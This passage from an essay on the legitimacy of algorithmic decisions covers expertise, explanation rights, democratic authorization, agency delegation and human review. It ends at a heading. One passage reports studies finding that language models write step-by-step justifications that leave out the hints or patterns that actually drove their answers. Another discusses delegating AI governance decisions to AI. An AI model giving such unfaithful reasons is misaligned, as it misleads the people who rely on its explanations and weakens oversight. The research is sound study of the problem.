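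Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. If only fairness mattered, a country could replace its elections with coin tosses, in which everyone has the same zero chance of influencing the result. Elections are better compared to jury trials. Evidence, cross-examination and discussion make a jury's verdicts fairly reliable, in a way that is recognisable from all qualified points of view. That reliability is part of why a verdict binds people, and within limits it binds them even when it is wrong. A jailer who privately concludes that a prisoner is innocent may not simply unlock the cell. A model with a better record than juries would not give the jailer that right either, though its record might be a good reason for a legislature to reform trials.

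### Does a public record change the argument?

Estlund's argument relies on people being able to reasonably doubt who the experts are. It is harder to doubt the expertise of a model whose successes and failures are public. If anyone can see that it predicts missed court dates better than judges do, a critic needs a better reason to reject it than a suspicion of hidden bias.

Viehoff (2016) argues in *Authority and Expertise* that following an expert is useful only if you can identify the expert more reliably than you can answer the question yourself. Suppose you are right 70 per cent of the time, a real expert 90 per cent and an impostor 50 per cent. If you can't tell the expert from the impostor and pick one at random, you will still be right only 70 per cent of the time. If you pick the real expert four times out of five, you will be right 82 per cent of the time. A record, such as the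 results of a public test of two rival models, can help you pick the better one.

A track record helps people identify experts when checking a result takes a different skill from producing it. Viehoff gives the example of a shoemaker, whom people can judge by whether the shoes fit. They can also compare doctors by their success in treating disease, even if they disagree about medicine in general. But people can assess someone's record on moral questions only against their own moral views. People with different views will therefore pick different moral experts, and none of those experts will have authority over the whole community.

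So a public record weakens Estlund's objection on questions of fact but does little to weaken it where people disagree about values. A parole board could publish the share of released prisoners who reoffended at each score, but that table would not show how much danger to the public justifies keeping someone in prison for another year. Any government that claims authority over parole also has to answer that question, because the prisoner gets a final decision, not conditional advice.

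In two of Viehoff's examples, an expert's authority depends on a duty that does not come from the expert. A doctor on a plane can direct another passenger in reviving someone without being an expert on whether that passenger has a duty to help. If citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease, they may have to follow the chief scientist's instructions on how to do it. A model could have a similar role, provided that its developers did not also get to choose the target and the threshold.

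Cyr thinks that for some decisions, who decides matters more than whether the decision is right. People may want a decision to be their own, to come from a responsible moral agent, or to follow a discussion that took its meaning seriously. Cyr calls authority over such matters existential rather than functional. Whether an issue is existential depends on how people regard it, so a society could let a system time its traffic lights and still insist that a person decide criminal sentences.

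### Replies from defenders of rule by the competent

*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes the political philosopher Jason Brennan, who denies that epistocracy depends on the expert/boss fallacy. He argues that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power over others, not that expertise entitles anyone to it. Because uninformed and irrational voters impose their choices on everyone else, he concludes that excluding them would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

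This is a better argument for automation than the simple appeal to expertise. A defendant can reasonably object to a judge who keeps making the same mistakes in predicting who will miss court. But disqualifying the judge doesn't give the model a right to decide, because the court could instead find a better judge, or give the same judge training or a checklist. Reasonable people can also disagree about who is incompetent, much as they disagree about who is an expert.

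Viehoff reports that other critics doubt Estlund's test can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified points of view. If Estlund can disregard racists' objections, an epistocrat might ask why objections from people who ignore a well-tested record should count. This seems a fair point about the record, but someone can accept every published figure about a parole model and still object to letting it decide. The epistocrat would have to disqualify that objection too.

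Epistocracy may also be more modest than the permanent elite Estlund describes. Danaher cites the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's point that a group might have better judgment on only a few decisions and for only a short time. That definition extends naturally to algorithms, although Danaher worries mainly that people may be unable to understand them. A narrow claim to better judgment is easier to test than a claim to general wisdom, but better judgment does not by itself establish authority, even over a single decision.

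A pure instrumentalist would say that deciding better does give a system the right to decide, since only results make a procedure legitimate. Danaher objects that this view could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. The instrumentalist can answer that the witnesses' suffering is one of the results. But then someone has to decide how much suffering an accurate verdict is worth, and the system's accuracy can't settle that.

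Viehoff gives competence a more modest role, as a reason to appoint someone to an office whose authority comes from elsewhere. If a less able candidate gets the job, that candidate has the powers of the office and the more able one does not. Likewise, a council can choose a fraud-detection model because it is the most accurate, but the council's legal powers determine what it may do with the scores.

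## Must a decision come with reasons its subjects can understand?

Even if a council has the legal power to use a fraud model and has chosen the most accurate one, its staff may be unable to tell a claimant why the model flagged their file. Several philosophers think this weakens the council's right to act on the model's score, but they disagree about what the council would have to explain and to whom.

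### The threat of algocracy

Danaher separates two complaints about government by algorithm. One is that agencies collect data about people covertly, which is a matter of privacy. The other is opacity. Even people who know what data an agency holds may be unable to follow how it gets from the data to a decision. His 2016 argument concerns opacity:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
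2. The more a government relies on algorithmic systems, the less people can do either.
3. So growing reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise rests on the moral equality of citizens. A government that coerces people owes them reasons they can examine. Danaher thinks a tax authority says too little if it tells taxpayers only that its software picks out those most likely to be evading tax. Taxpayers need not follow every detail of the software, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses.

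Danaher supports the second premise with the example of Amazon warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. A book may end up beside a kettle, and workers can find things only by following the route the software gives them. They know that the purpose is efficiency, but none of them could keep track of the shelves unaided. He fears that public administration will become just as hard to understand, one useful system at a time. Legislators could end the secrecy that protects many systems, though powerful interests would resist. They would find it harder to do anything about models whose rules even their developers can't interpret, or about the way each new system depends on many older ones.

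Few governments have ever fully met the requirement in the first premise, since most taxpayers can't follow the tax code. Danaher replies that deference to experts is a compromise that we should give up if we can. The premise is easier to defend as a matter of degree, so that the less people can understand a decision, the more a government needs to show in its favour. In this weaker form, the premise still supports the claim that opacity threatens legitimacy, but it doesn't show that every opaque decision is illegitimate.

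### Resistance and accommodation

One response is to resist by blocking or dismantling the systems. The technology writer Evgeny Morozov has called for sabotage. Danaher doubts that resistance is practical, because the devices that supply the data are everywhere and people hardly notice them. He also doubts that it is desirable, because software can help an understaffed tax authority catch more evasion and so collect more money for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can also protect minorities from prejudiced officials. Danaher does not fully endorse this, since programmers can build the same prejudices into software, but he thinks careful designers might reduce them. If so, dismantling the systems could make procedures less fair as well as less effective.

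The other response is accommodation, which means keeping the systems and finding ways for people to keep up with them. Danaher considers four proposals.

| Proposal | Danaher's main doubt |
|---|---|
| Require people to review what the system does | Reviewers may not understand it, and if only specialists do, power passes to them |
| Improve people's reasoning with drugs or implants | Even the most able human being could not follow some of these systems |
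| Let citizens monitor officials in return | Recordings of officials don't explain how the software works |
| Give everyone a software assistant of their own | People would depend on its makers, and might simply defer to it |

The last proposal has become much more familiar since 2016, as anyone with a chatbot can now ask it what an official letter means. But the chatbot can work only with what the agency has disclosed. Danaher's worry about deference comes from chess, where top players could be at a disadvantage when teamed with a computer because they were too inclined to overrule it. Someone who learned that lesson and always followed their assistant would get good advice without better understanding how the government had treated them.

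Danaher concludes that some combination of legal limits on systems and better-equipped citizens might work, but he is pessimistic about getting both in time, partly because he wants people to understand a great deal.

### Explanations owed to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar argues that a community which authorises people to govern also limits what they may do and can withdraw its permission. It can't enforce those limits, or know when to withdraw permission, unless it can find out how those who govern use their power. Those who govern must therefore be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether they had the authority to decide and followed proper procedures. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.

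Lazar illustrates this with a town that wants 100 litter constables. A computer picks residents at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You can't distinguish this person from a bossy stranger, and neither can anyone else. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give its constables authority.

In his view, explanations are owed first to the political community, and only then to the person a decision is about. Suppose an agency uses a system that nobody authorised, and it correctly refuses a benefit to someone who doesn't qualify. That person may have little to complain about, but other citizens have grounds for complaint, because they are entitled to determine who governs them and how. So an agency need not send an explanation with every decision, as long as it can produce one when the public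 asks.

Citizens need to know which rules the agency applied and who approved them, what data the developers used, whether similar people got similar results, and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the decision. The agency does not have to explain every parameter of its model. It could supply much of this information even for a model that nobody fully understands. People can check a human official's decision in the same way, without knowing the official's private motives.

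Lazar also argues that a community governs itself less if it can't understand its own decisions. He compares such a community to someone who bases every choice on a horoscope and happens to do well. That person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison fits a well-tested model poorly, because the horoscope reader succeeds by luck, whereas a community can have good evidence that its model works. But a community that knows only that its model works still can't say whether it agrees with the reasons for a particular decision.

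### What the person refused can do with an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) starts from the individual instead. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. Vredenburgh sees a milder version in Washington, D.C., where the school system began using a complex, proprietary model in 2009 to help decide which teachers to dismiss. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues lost their jobs, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain.

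Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to influence the rules they live under, plan how to meet them, and get mistakes corrected. The need is greatest in institutions they can't realistically avoid, whether public or private. People need to know what generally leads to the result they want in order to plan, and they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it in order to influence it or challenge a decision.

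A fragment of evidence is often not enough for people to tell whether they can contest a decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, but he learned nothing else. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination based on Behm's bipolar disorder and filed a complaint with the federal regulator. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and unless the employer says why it thinks the test matters, they can't tell whether they have anything to contest.

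The most serious objection is cost. A short explanation may leave out what the applicant needs, a full one may be too technical to use, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should describe their rules in general terms and provide free expert advisers. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could call to ask which signature they had missed. An adviser who hears from many claimants can also notice patterns that no single claimant would see.

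Some models are too complicated to summarise accurately enough in general terms. For these, Vredenburgh's answer depends on the stakes. If an institution is imposing serious harms or withholding something people are entitled to, she thinks it may not use a system that leaves them unable to learn how to comply. She allows vaguer explanations for competitive benefits such as jobs, as long as all the candidates are equally well informed.

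### One loan refusal, three explanations

People who demand an explanation may want different things. Suppose a woman who already owes £11,000 elsewhere applies for a loan. The bank's model estimates a 12.1 per cent chance that she will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent.

She might ask how the model works. Suppose that, for people with her income, the model squares their existing debt in thousands of pounds and divides by ten, so her estimate is 11²/10, or 12.1 per cent. A real model might combine hundreds of facts in a way that nobody could write out in a letter.

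She might instead ask what would have changed the outcome. If she had owed £10,000, the estimate would have been 10 per cent and the bank would have lent her the money. This answer is useful to her, and the bank can find it by trying different figures, without understanding the model. But she may learn from it only how to get approved, not how to become a safer borrower. If she secretly borrows £1,000 from her sister to pay off part of her debt, she will get the loan even though she owes as much as before. Vredenburgh would therefore rather tell people what helps borrowers repay. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, adds that the public needs much more than such "what if" answers, including what choices the developers made and what values they built in.

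Finally, she might ask why the rule is justified. Suppose the bank earns £1,000 on a loan that a customer repays and loses £9,000 on one that a customer doesn't. If the chance of default is *p*, its expected profit is

1,000 × (1 − *p*) − 9,000 × *p*

which is zero when *p* is 0.1. Above 10 per cent, the bank would lose money on average. This is a reason for the threshold that she can understand and dispute. She might accept the arithmetic and still argue that student debt shouldn't count in the same way as gambling debt, or that a bank with public support should take some losses.

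She could have any one of these answers without the others. The formula does not explain why the threshold is 10 per cent. The profit calculation would be just as good if the model were completely opaque, provided its estimates were accurate.

### Is a justification enough?

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that justification is the goal worth pursuing. Their argument relies on the distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. There can be good normative reasons for a refusal even if those reasons played no part in producing it.

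They are sceptical of software meant to explain opaque models. One leading method, LIME, builds a simple model that gives the same result as the opaque one for a single person. In the bank's case, it might fit a straight line to the curve at £11,000 of debt, where each extra £1,000 adds about 2.2 percentage points to the risk. For someone who owes £3,000, an extra £1,000 adds only about 0.6 points. Extending the line to £3,000 would give a risk of −5.5 per cent, which is impossible. The line is accurate only near £11,000, so it would mislead an applicant who took it for the bank's general rule.

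Babic and colleagues think that people can often do without a true account of the mechanism. Scientists still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. An American appeal court checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what really moved the judge. Understanding also doesn't guarantee trust. If a clear and otherwise fair formula for allocating donated organs lowered patients' chances if they drove a red sports car, anyone who understood the formula would trust it less.

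That example also shows why transparency is useful, since people can object to the sports car rule because they can see it. If the hospital had published only a sound medical reason for each refusal, the rule might have stayed hidden. Similarly, a bank could tell one applicant that her debts were too high and another that his work history was too short. Both reasons might be respectable, yet the bank might be lending to people in a richer district with the same debts and work histories. An auditor could discover this by comparing similar applicants, without inspecting the model. So justifications can replace transparency only if someone independent also checks that the decision-maker applies them consistently.

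Language models make this problem more pressing because they can write a plausible justification for almost any decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote step-by-step arguments for it, but almost never mentioned the pattern that had influenced them.

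Newer models that reason at length before answering can also give reasons that leave out what influenced their answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Anthropic and DeepSeek have since released more capable models, so these figures may not describe current ones.

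A model that refused an applicant a loan because of her address could therefore write a persuasive paragraph attributing the refusal to her debts. Bank staff could compare the paragraph with her file and the lending policy to check whether her debts would justify a refusal. To find out whether the paragraph describes how the model reached its decision, they would have to test the model, for example by changing the address and seeing whether it still refuses the loan.

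### Does opacity itself make a decision illegitimate?

Marinus Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, argues that following guidance we can't understand need not undermine our agency. A child who avoids a hot stove because his parents told him to is kept from harm even if he doesn't know that it burns. Ferreira calls this "mere conformity" and thinks that adults depend on it constantly, for instance when they follow medical advice. People achieve more by dividing up the work of deliberation than any of them could by reasoning alone. A bank manager can rely on a model in the same way, even if nobody can explain how it sorts applicants, as long as it reliably picks out those who will repay.

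Ferreira admits that mere conformity is second best. People who don't understand their guidance are bad at extending it to new cases, and they may not notice when a model has learned to rely on an accidental feature of its training data, such as the rulers that doctors often place beside cancerous lesions. He also assumes that the process is successful and has a worthwhile purpose, and he accepts that some practices, perhaps including legal judgment, may require real understanding.

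This is a good defence of the manager's use of the model, but a much weaker defence of how the bank treats the applicant. Her agency depends on knowing what she can do next, and like a claimant refused an advance, she gets no guidance on that from the model.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, questions a different part of Danaher's argument. He holds that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to further wrongs, in which rulers breach their obligations to the public or violate its rights. But algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by those obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and that anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs new arguments.

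His first point explains why opacity matters more in some places than in others. Few people would mind if a benefits office used an inscrutable program to decide which printer to use, because the office owes nobody an explanation for that. The point about obligations matters most if an algorithm itself governs. In a bank or a benefits office, people hold power through the model, and they keep their duties when they use it. An official who owes a claimant a reason for refusing an advance still owes it when the software can't supply one.

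How often anyone owes such a reason is disputed. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. They reject, for example, a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, which is the kind a refused claimant is most likely to ask for.

Vredenburgh defends the right to an explanation but accepts its limits. People who learn why an office refused them a benefit can't get the refusal overturned unless they can also appeal, and an appeal is of little use to people who can't tell whether they have grounds for one. She adds that when people have very few routes to something they badly need, creating more routes is sometimes better than giving better advice about the existing ones. In a town with a single lender, a second lender with different criteria might help a refused applicant more than a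 more detailed explanation from the first.

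## Who can authorize the delegation?

A customer who chooses between two lenders in a town has arguably agreed to let the chosen lender's model judge the application, but if the town has only one lender, its right to use the model needs another basis. Stone and Mittelstadt consider three theories that philosophers developed to justify state power: consent, reasons that everyone could accept, and democratic authorization. They are most hopeful about democratic authorization, but unelected agencies, programmers and suppliers end up with much of the power that a legislature grants.

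### Consent

The consent theory starts from people's freedom to run their own lives. Someone who gives up part of that freedom because it suits them is still exercising it, so they are not wronged by the power they grant. A simple example is a patient who chooses a tool to calculate a drug dose. But consent counts only if people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative.

Job applicants can't consent to a system if they don't know that the employer uses one. Telling them would help, but Stone and Mittelstadt think that to give informed consent, applicants would also need to know about the training data, how the employer uses the output and what results to expect. They also think many people could never understand the model well enough. This standard may be too strict, since patients can consent to a drug without knowing how it works, as long as they know its likely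 effects and risks. An employer could provide similar information about a model.

The lack of alternatives is harder to fix. A defendant can't choose a different court, and a borrower gains little from choosing between banks if they all use automated systems. Even when an alternative exists, some people may be unable to use it. If one school admits pupils by algorithm and another, ten miles away, does not, parents with a car can choose between them, but their neighbours without one can't. On the consent theory, the same admissions system may be legitimate for the parents with a car and illegitimate for their neighbours. Consent fails most often for those with the least power, because poorer people generally have fewer alternatives.

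Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can justify low-stakes systems, such as one that recommends music, because people can reasonably do without them. It can't justify a fraud check on someone who needs a benefit advance to buy food.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

The philosopher John Rawls assumed that reasonable people will always disagree about religion and morality. He held that power is legitimate only if those who hold it follow a constitution whose essential parts no reasonable person would reject. He thought they must also be able to defend those parts with public reasons, which draw on common sense, uncontroversial science and shared values such as equal basic liberties. Estlund's requirement that authority be acceptable to all qualified points of view belongs to the same tradition.

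Reuben Binns, whose proposal Stone and Mittelstadt discuss, applies public reason to automated decisions. If a bank and an applicant disagree about a lending model, the bank should defend it by standards of evidence and morality that all reasonable people could accept. This also limits which complaints are valid. If landlords have long favoured tenants of one religion and a new scoring system removes that advantage, the tenants who lose it have no valid complaint, because not all reasonable people could accept their religion as a reason for favouring them.

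Stone and Mittelstadt object that Rawls meant public reason to settle fundamental questions about rights and institutions. Building a model raises narrower questions, which shared values may leave open, such as what level of predicted risk should lead to jail. Suppose a court sees 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 would commit a crime if released. At one risk threshold, its model recommends jailing 300 people, including 150 of those 200. At a higher threshold, it recommends jailing 150 people, including 100 of the 200. If the court follows the model, raising the threshold spares 100 people who would not have committed a crime from jail, but 50 more people commit crimes.

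Some citizens care more about safety and will prefer the lower threshold, while others care more about liberty and will prefer the higher one. Stone and Mittelstadt think people must fall back on private convictions to answer such questions. In this example, though, both sides appeal to values that everyone shares and disagree only about how to weigh them.

Public reason can still rule out some options, such as a model that jails people for their religion. Stone and Mittelstadt also think it may settle more questions when the people affected share many beliefs, as members of a profession might, or when a system is so important that it becomes part of the basic structure of society. In most other cases, public reason leaves several acceptable options, and someone has to choose among them.

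### Democratic authorization

A vote is one way to choose a threshold. People who live together inevitably limit one another's freedom, so on the democratic view, the objection to power is that some people get to decide for others. Democracy addresses this objection by giving every citizen equal influence, so those who wanted a different threshold had as much say as those who got their way. In the published version of their paper, Stone and Mittelstadt call this approach more promising and more broadly applicable than the other two.

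Millions of people can't vote on every model, but they can elect representatives to decide for them. Stone and Mittelstadt, following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, argue that this preserves voters' equal influence if they choose between clear policies and can contest what their representatives do afterwards. Legislators don't need to be engineers to do this. They already authorize companies to sell insurance, require them to hold enough capital and forbid them to discriminate, without setting anyone's premium. They could regulate automated systems in the same way and leave the technical decisions to experts.

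Citizens don't have equal influence in any country, because wealth and education give some much more than others. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a flawed democracy can still provide some.

The comparison with insurance works only if legislators can separate technical decisions from political ones. Changing the court's threshold affects who goes to jail, even though it may look like a software setting. A law that left all such settings to experts would authorize the system in name only, because the experts would make the policy. Legislators would at least have to decide what the model should predict, how to set the threshold and what may happen to people who score above it.

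Some people subject to these decisions also have no vote. The DWP's model also flags people who are not UK nationals, many of whom can't vote in a general election, so equal influence among citizens doesn't explain what entitles the department to check them. A majority may also vote for a system that treats a minority badly. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that democracy doesn't guarantee fair results, and would therefore keep public reason for constitutional essentials, to limit what a majority may choose.

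### Does a new system need fresh authorization?

Legislatures have already given courts, benefits offices and lenders the power to decide. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, Himmelreich thinks these bodies need no further authorization to add AI. Stone and Mittelstadt themselves want new authorization whenever AI brings in a new party or changes the power.

Taken literally, their principle is too strict. A benefits office gets a new party whenever it hires a clerk, and its power may change a little whenever it redesigns a form, but nobody expects Parliament to vote on either. A more workable test might be whether the legislature's original decision could reasonably cover the change. This test would also fit their exception for lenders with established rights. The original decision would cover a court that moves its paper files to a database, but probably not one that starts to rely on a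 private company's risk score, such as COMPAS.

Stone and Mittelstadt worry that a British trial of a ChatGPT-powered chatbot that answers questions about government websites could give OpenAI control over people's access to public services. This worry seems premature while people can still read the websites themselves, but it would be serious if the chatbot became the only way to reach a government office.

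The two sides disagree less about what to do. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. Stone and Mittelstadt don't ask for mass participation, and they endorse Himmelreich's suggestion to rely on existing legislatures and regulators. The disagreement matters most when an agency adopts a system without consulting anyone. On Himmelreich's view, the agency could apparently go ahead under its existing powers, whereas Stone and Mittelstadt would want it to show that those powers are enough to authorize the system.

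### Following the law for the law's own reasons

An agency with the power to decide may still use a method that the legislature never approved. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on political theorists who argue that a public decision is democratically legitimate only if it serves the lawmaker's goals and is based on reasons that connect it to those goals and are available to the people affected.

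An accurate decision can fail this test. A judge who convicts a guilty person by tossing a coin reaches the correct verdict for a bad reason. If police fined the owners of sports cars because those cars are often caught speeding, most of the people fined might have been speeding, but the police would have no evidence about any particular driver. A model can likewise refuse benefits to people who are in fact ineligible, but do so because of a pattern that is not in the law and that nobody can identify.

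This argument is strongest when applying the law depends on what someone has done or how much they earn. It is weaker when the law requires a prediction, as New York's bail law did. A model that estimates whether a defendant will miss court at least makes the prediction that law required, but it might use facts that the lawmaker would consider irrelevant, such as the income of the defendant's neighbours.

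The theorists would still let an agency use an opaque model if it adopted the model publicly and stated its reasons, so that citizens could judge the choice. They would also require that people can appeal to a body that doesn't use machine learning, where someone has to connect the facts of the case to the law.

### How legislatures delegate to agencies

Agencies, rather than legislatures, make most public decisions, and American courts have spent a century working out when this is acceptable. The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, but Congress has delegated much of it to agencies. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) sets out the usual justification. A few hundred legislators can't become experts in railways, disease control and nuclear energy, or keep up with changes in every field. An agency can specialize, adapt its policies to circumstances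 and use its judgment in unusual cases.

Courts allow Congress to delegate in this way if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The standard is low, and courts have even accepted an instruction to act in the "public interest". The Supreme Court struck down two delegations in 1935, but few challenges succeeded in the following decades. Bull (2025), in *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions*, reports that many people believe the Court might tighten the standard. Before making a binding rule, agencies also generally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain their decision, which people can then challenge in court.

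### Can an agency pass its power to a model?

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that machine learning can fit within these rules. Every model needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximize or minimize. They argue that if "the public interest" is clear enough to guide an agency, a precise numerical goal must be too.

Courts are much more suspicious when Congress delegates power to private parties. Coglianese and Lehr think this is mainly because private parties have interests of their own, which algorithms lack. Officials also stay in control, since they specify the model and can reject its output or switch it off. Coglianese and Lehr compare a model to a thermometer, arguing that an official who uses a thermometer to work out how cold to store fish has not delegated the decision to it. A federal court accepted a similar argument when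 the communications regulator relied on a private company's measurements of radio audiences. Coglianese has since suggested that algorithms might prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than people, though perhaps less empathic ones.

Some models are more like thermometers than others. A piece of fish has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, and a second thermometer can check the first. There is no comparable fact about how many hours of home care a disabled person should get, because someone first has to decide what counts as need and how much of it the state should meet.

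The argument about objective functions has a similar weakness. An intelligible principle must come from Congress, but an agency or its supplier will usually choose the objective function. Suppose a law tells an agency to give disabled people enough help to live at home. One developer might train a model to predict how many hours of care nurses approved in the past. Another might train it to estimate how many hours would keep each person out of hospital. Both objectives are precise, but Congress chose neither, and the same person could receive very different amounts of care depending on which one the developer used.

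Coglianese and Lehr expect that agencies will usually adopt models under existing laws, without specific permission from Congress. They see no general legal problem with this, because an agency head may also rely on subordinates, as long as the head can overrule them. They also expected courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so agencies can count on less help from the courts than they could in 2017. According to Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, the Court abandoned it because it left agencies with too much autonomy and too little oversight.

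### What if the agency loses its expertise?

Calo and Citron reply that Coglianese and Lehr apply the legal test without considering the reasons for it. Congress may delegate to agencies because they have expertise and can use judgment, and an agency that doesn't understand its own software has given up both. Arkansas, for example, used to send nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed. After the state replaced their assessments with an algorithm, officials admitted they did not know how it worked. Calo and Citron suggest that if an agency only buys software and does what it recommends, Congress could buy the software directly.

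Stone and Mittelstadt criticize this argument for treating expertise as a source of legitimacy, when expertise concerns how well people use power rather than who should have it. But expertise can be a condition of authority without being its source. Surgeons need more than skill to be licensed, but they may lose their licence if they lose their skill. Similarly, an agency gets its power from Congress, but it has a weaker claim to keep that power if it can no longer do what Congress relied on it to do.

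Bell (2021) argues that machine learning conflicts with other principles of administrative law. Agencies are supposed to judge people individually by criteria they have announced, and to make rules that rationally serve their purposes. An unexpected correlation that nobody can explain may meet neither requirement, even if it predicts well.

Calo and Citron draw their examples from lawsuits, mostly against state agencies, and acknowledge that these may be unusually bad cases. They also accept that officials could learn to understand their systems, but doubt that many will. They want agencies to adopt technology when it adds to the agencies' own expertise. One possible example, which they don't fully endorse, is a system that helped police in Charlotte, North Carolina, identify officers at risk of misconduct. Managers can learn something new from a tool like that and still decide for themselves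 what to do.

### When programmers and suppliers make the policy

Programmers can make policy without anyone intending it. Calo and Citron describe a system Colorado used to manage public benefits, which contained more than 900 rules that the state had never put out for public comment. Some had no basis in law. For instance, the system required staff to ask applicants whether they were beggars, and it denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law. Programmers usually introduce such rules by mistake, but the effect on an applicant is the same as if the legislature had passed a harsher law.

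Buying a system can also take policy out of public view. An agency normally has to consult the public before changing its eligibility rules, but if the change comes inside software, officials may treat it as a purchase. The legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger call this "procurement as policy". An agency could avoid the problem by publishing the proposed target and threshold for comment before it signs a contract.

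Calo and Citron distinguish delegating decisions to software from ordinary outsourcing. A private contractor who assesses claims may be hard to supervise, but can still know the subject, give reasons and respond to unusual cases. When an agency replaces its assessors with software that neither it nor the supplier can explain, there may be nobody left who can do this.

### Delegating the governance of AI to AI

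Caputo considers whether the people who govern AI should delegate some of their decisions to it. AI companies, for example, have to decide when a new model is capable enough to need a full risk evaluation, and where to look for dangerous behaviour. An AI system might soon make these decisions better than the people who supervise it. Congress has a similar problem when it delegates to agencies, which know more than it does and may not share its aims.

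Caputo draws several lessons from how American law handles that problem. People should delegate for limited purposes and with clear guidance. They might keep the most serious matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, under close human control. They should also require the system to consider public comments and give its real reasons, just as courts don't let agencies invent a justification afterwards. Under these rules, an AI system could research and propose a threshold for risk evaluations, and an accountable person would accept or reject it.

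Procedures like these let people supervise experts who know more than they do. A judge who knows little about toxic chemicals can still check whether an agency considered the evidence and answered its critics. Such a check works less well if the stated reasons are not the real ones, as was often the case in Anthropic's experiments with reasoning models. Caputo hopes that by inspecting a model's workings, we could eventually learn more about its reasons than we can about an official's.

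Officials who ignore the law can lose their jobs or reputations, which gives them a reason to follow it. It is unclear what would give an AI system a similar reason, and procedures can't remove this difference either. Any penalty for misusing delegated power would therefore have to fall on the people who deployed the system.

### Private firms that make rules for the public

Some firms make rules for the public even though no legislature gave them power that they could delegate. Abiri points out that social media platforms decide whose posts get attention, search engines influence what people learn, and AI developers decide what their models will and won't say. Users may accept the terms, but their consent is weak if everyone they want to reach uses the same platform.

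Some firms have responded by imitating public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews decisions about what people may post and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks that such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary, but that having one doesn't justify Meta being the one to make the rules.

Abiri proposes that public institutions write the most important rules. Anthropic already guides its models with a written "constitution". Abiri would keep that method but have a legislature, regulator or other recognized public body adopt the text, with help from representative panels of citizens. The body would publish its reasons and revise the text regularly. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the descriptive sense, and so mainly claims that people would be more likely to accept such rules. But the proposal would also give citizens more equal influence over the rules, which is what Stone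 and Mittelstadt think makes power rightful.

It is harder to say which public should write the rules for a model that people use all over the world. Abiri suggests a common text with local additions, but there is no world legislature to write the common part. Governments could also abuse the power to decide what chatbots may say, and a government that doesn't answer to voters can't give the rules democratic authority. A more modest approach would be to regulate AI developers like insurers. A legislature could require them to publish their rules, hear appeals and avoid discrimination, but let them write most of the rules.

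## Does human review make an automated decision legitimate?

Legislatures that allow automated decisions often require human review, which gives a person the power to check, change or overturn a system's output before or after it takes effect. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But reviewers catch fewer errors than legislators assume, and they can make a good system less accurate. The better arguments for review are that it makes someone answerable for the decision and keeps people able to judge for themselves.

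### What a reviewer is supposed to add

The most obvious purpose of review is to correct the system's errors. A reviewer can also consider facts the software has no field for, as in the home-care assessment of the amputee.

Human review can also serve purposes that have less to do with accuracy. As *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out, software can make it seem that nobody is responsible for a decision, and people may find a decision easier to dispute when they know who made it. They may also feel more respected by an institution if somebody will listen to a correction or to mitigating circumstances.

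A review process can provide accountability, error correction or a fair hearing without providing all three. A clerk who approves every output gives the public someone to blame but corrects no errors. A second program might correct many errors, but nobody could hold it to account. A sympathetic official might listen carefully and then make a worse decision than the software did.

### How a reviewer can add errors

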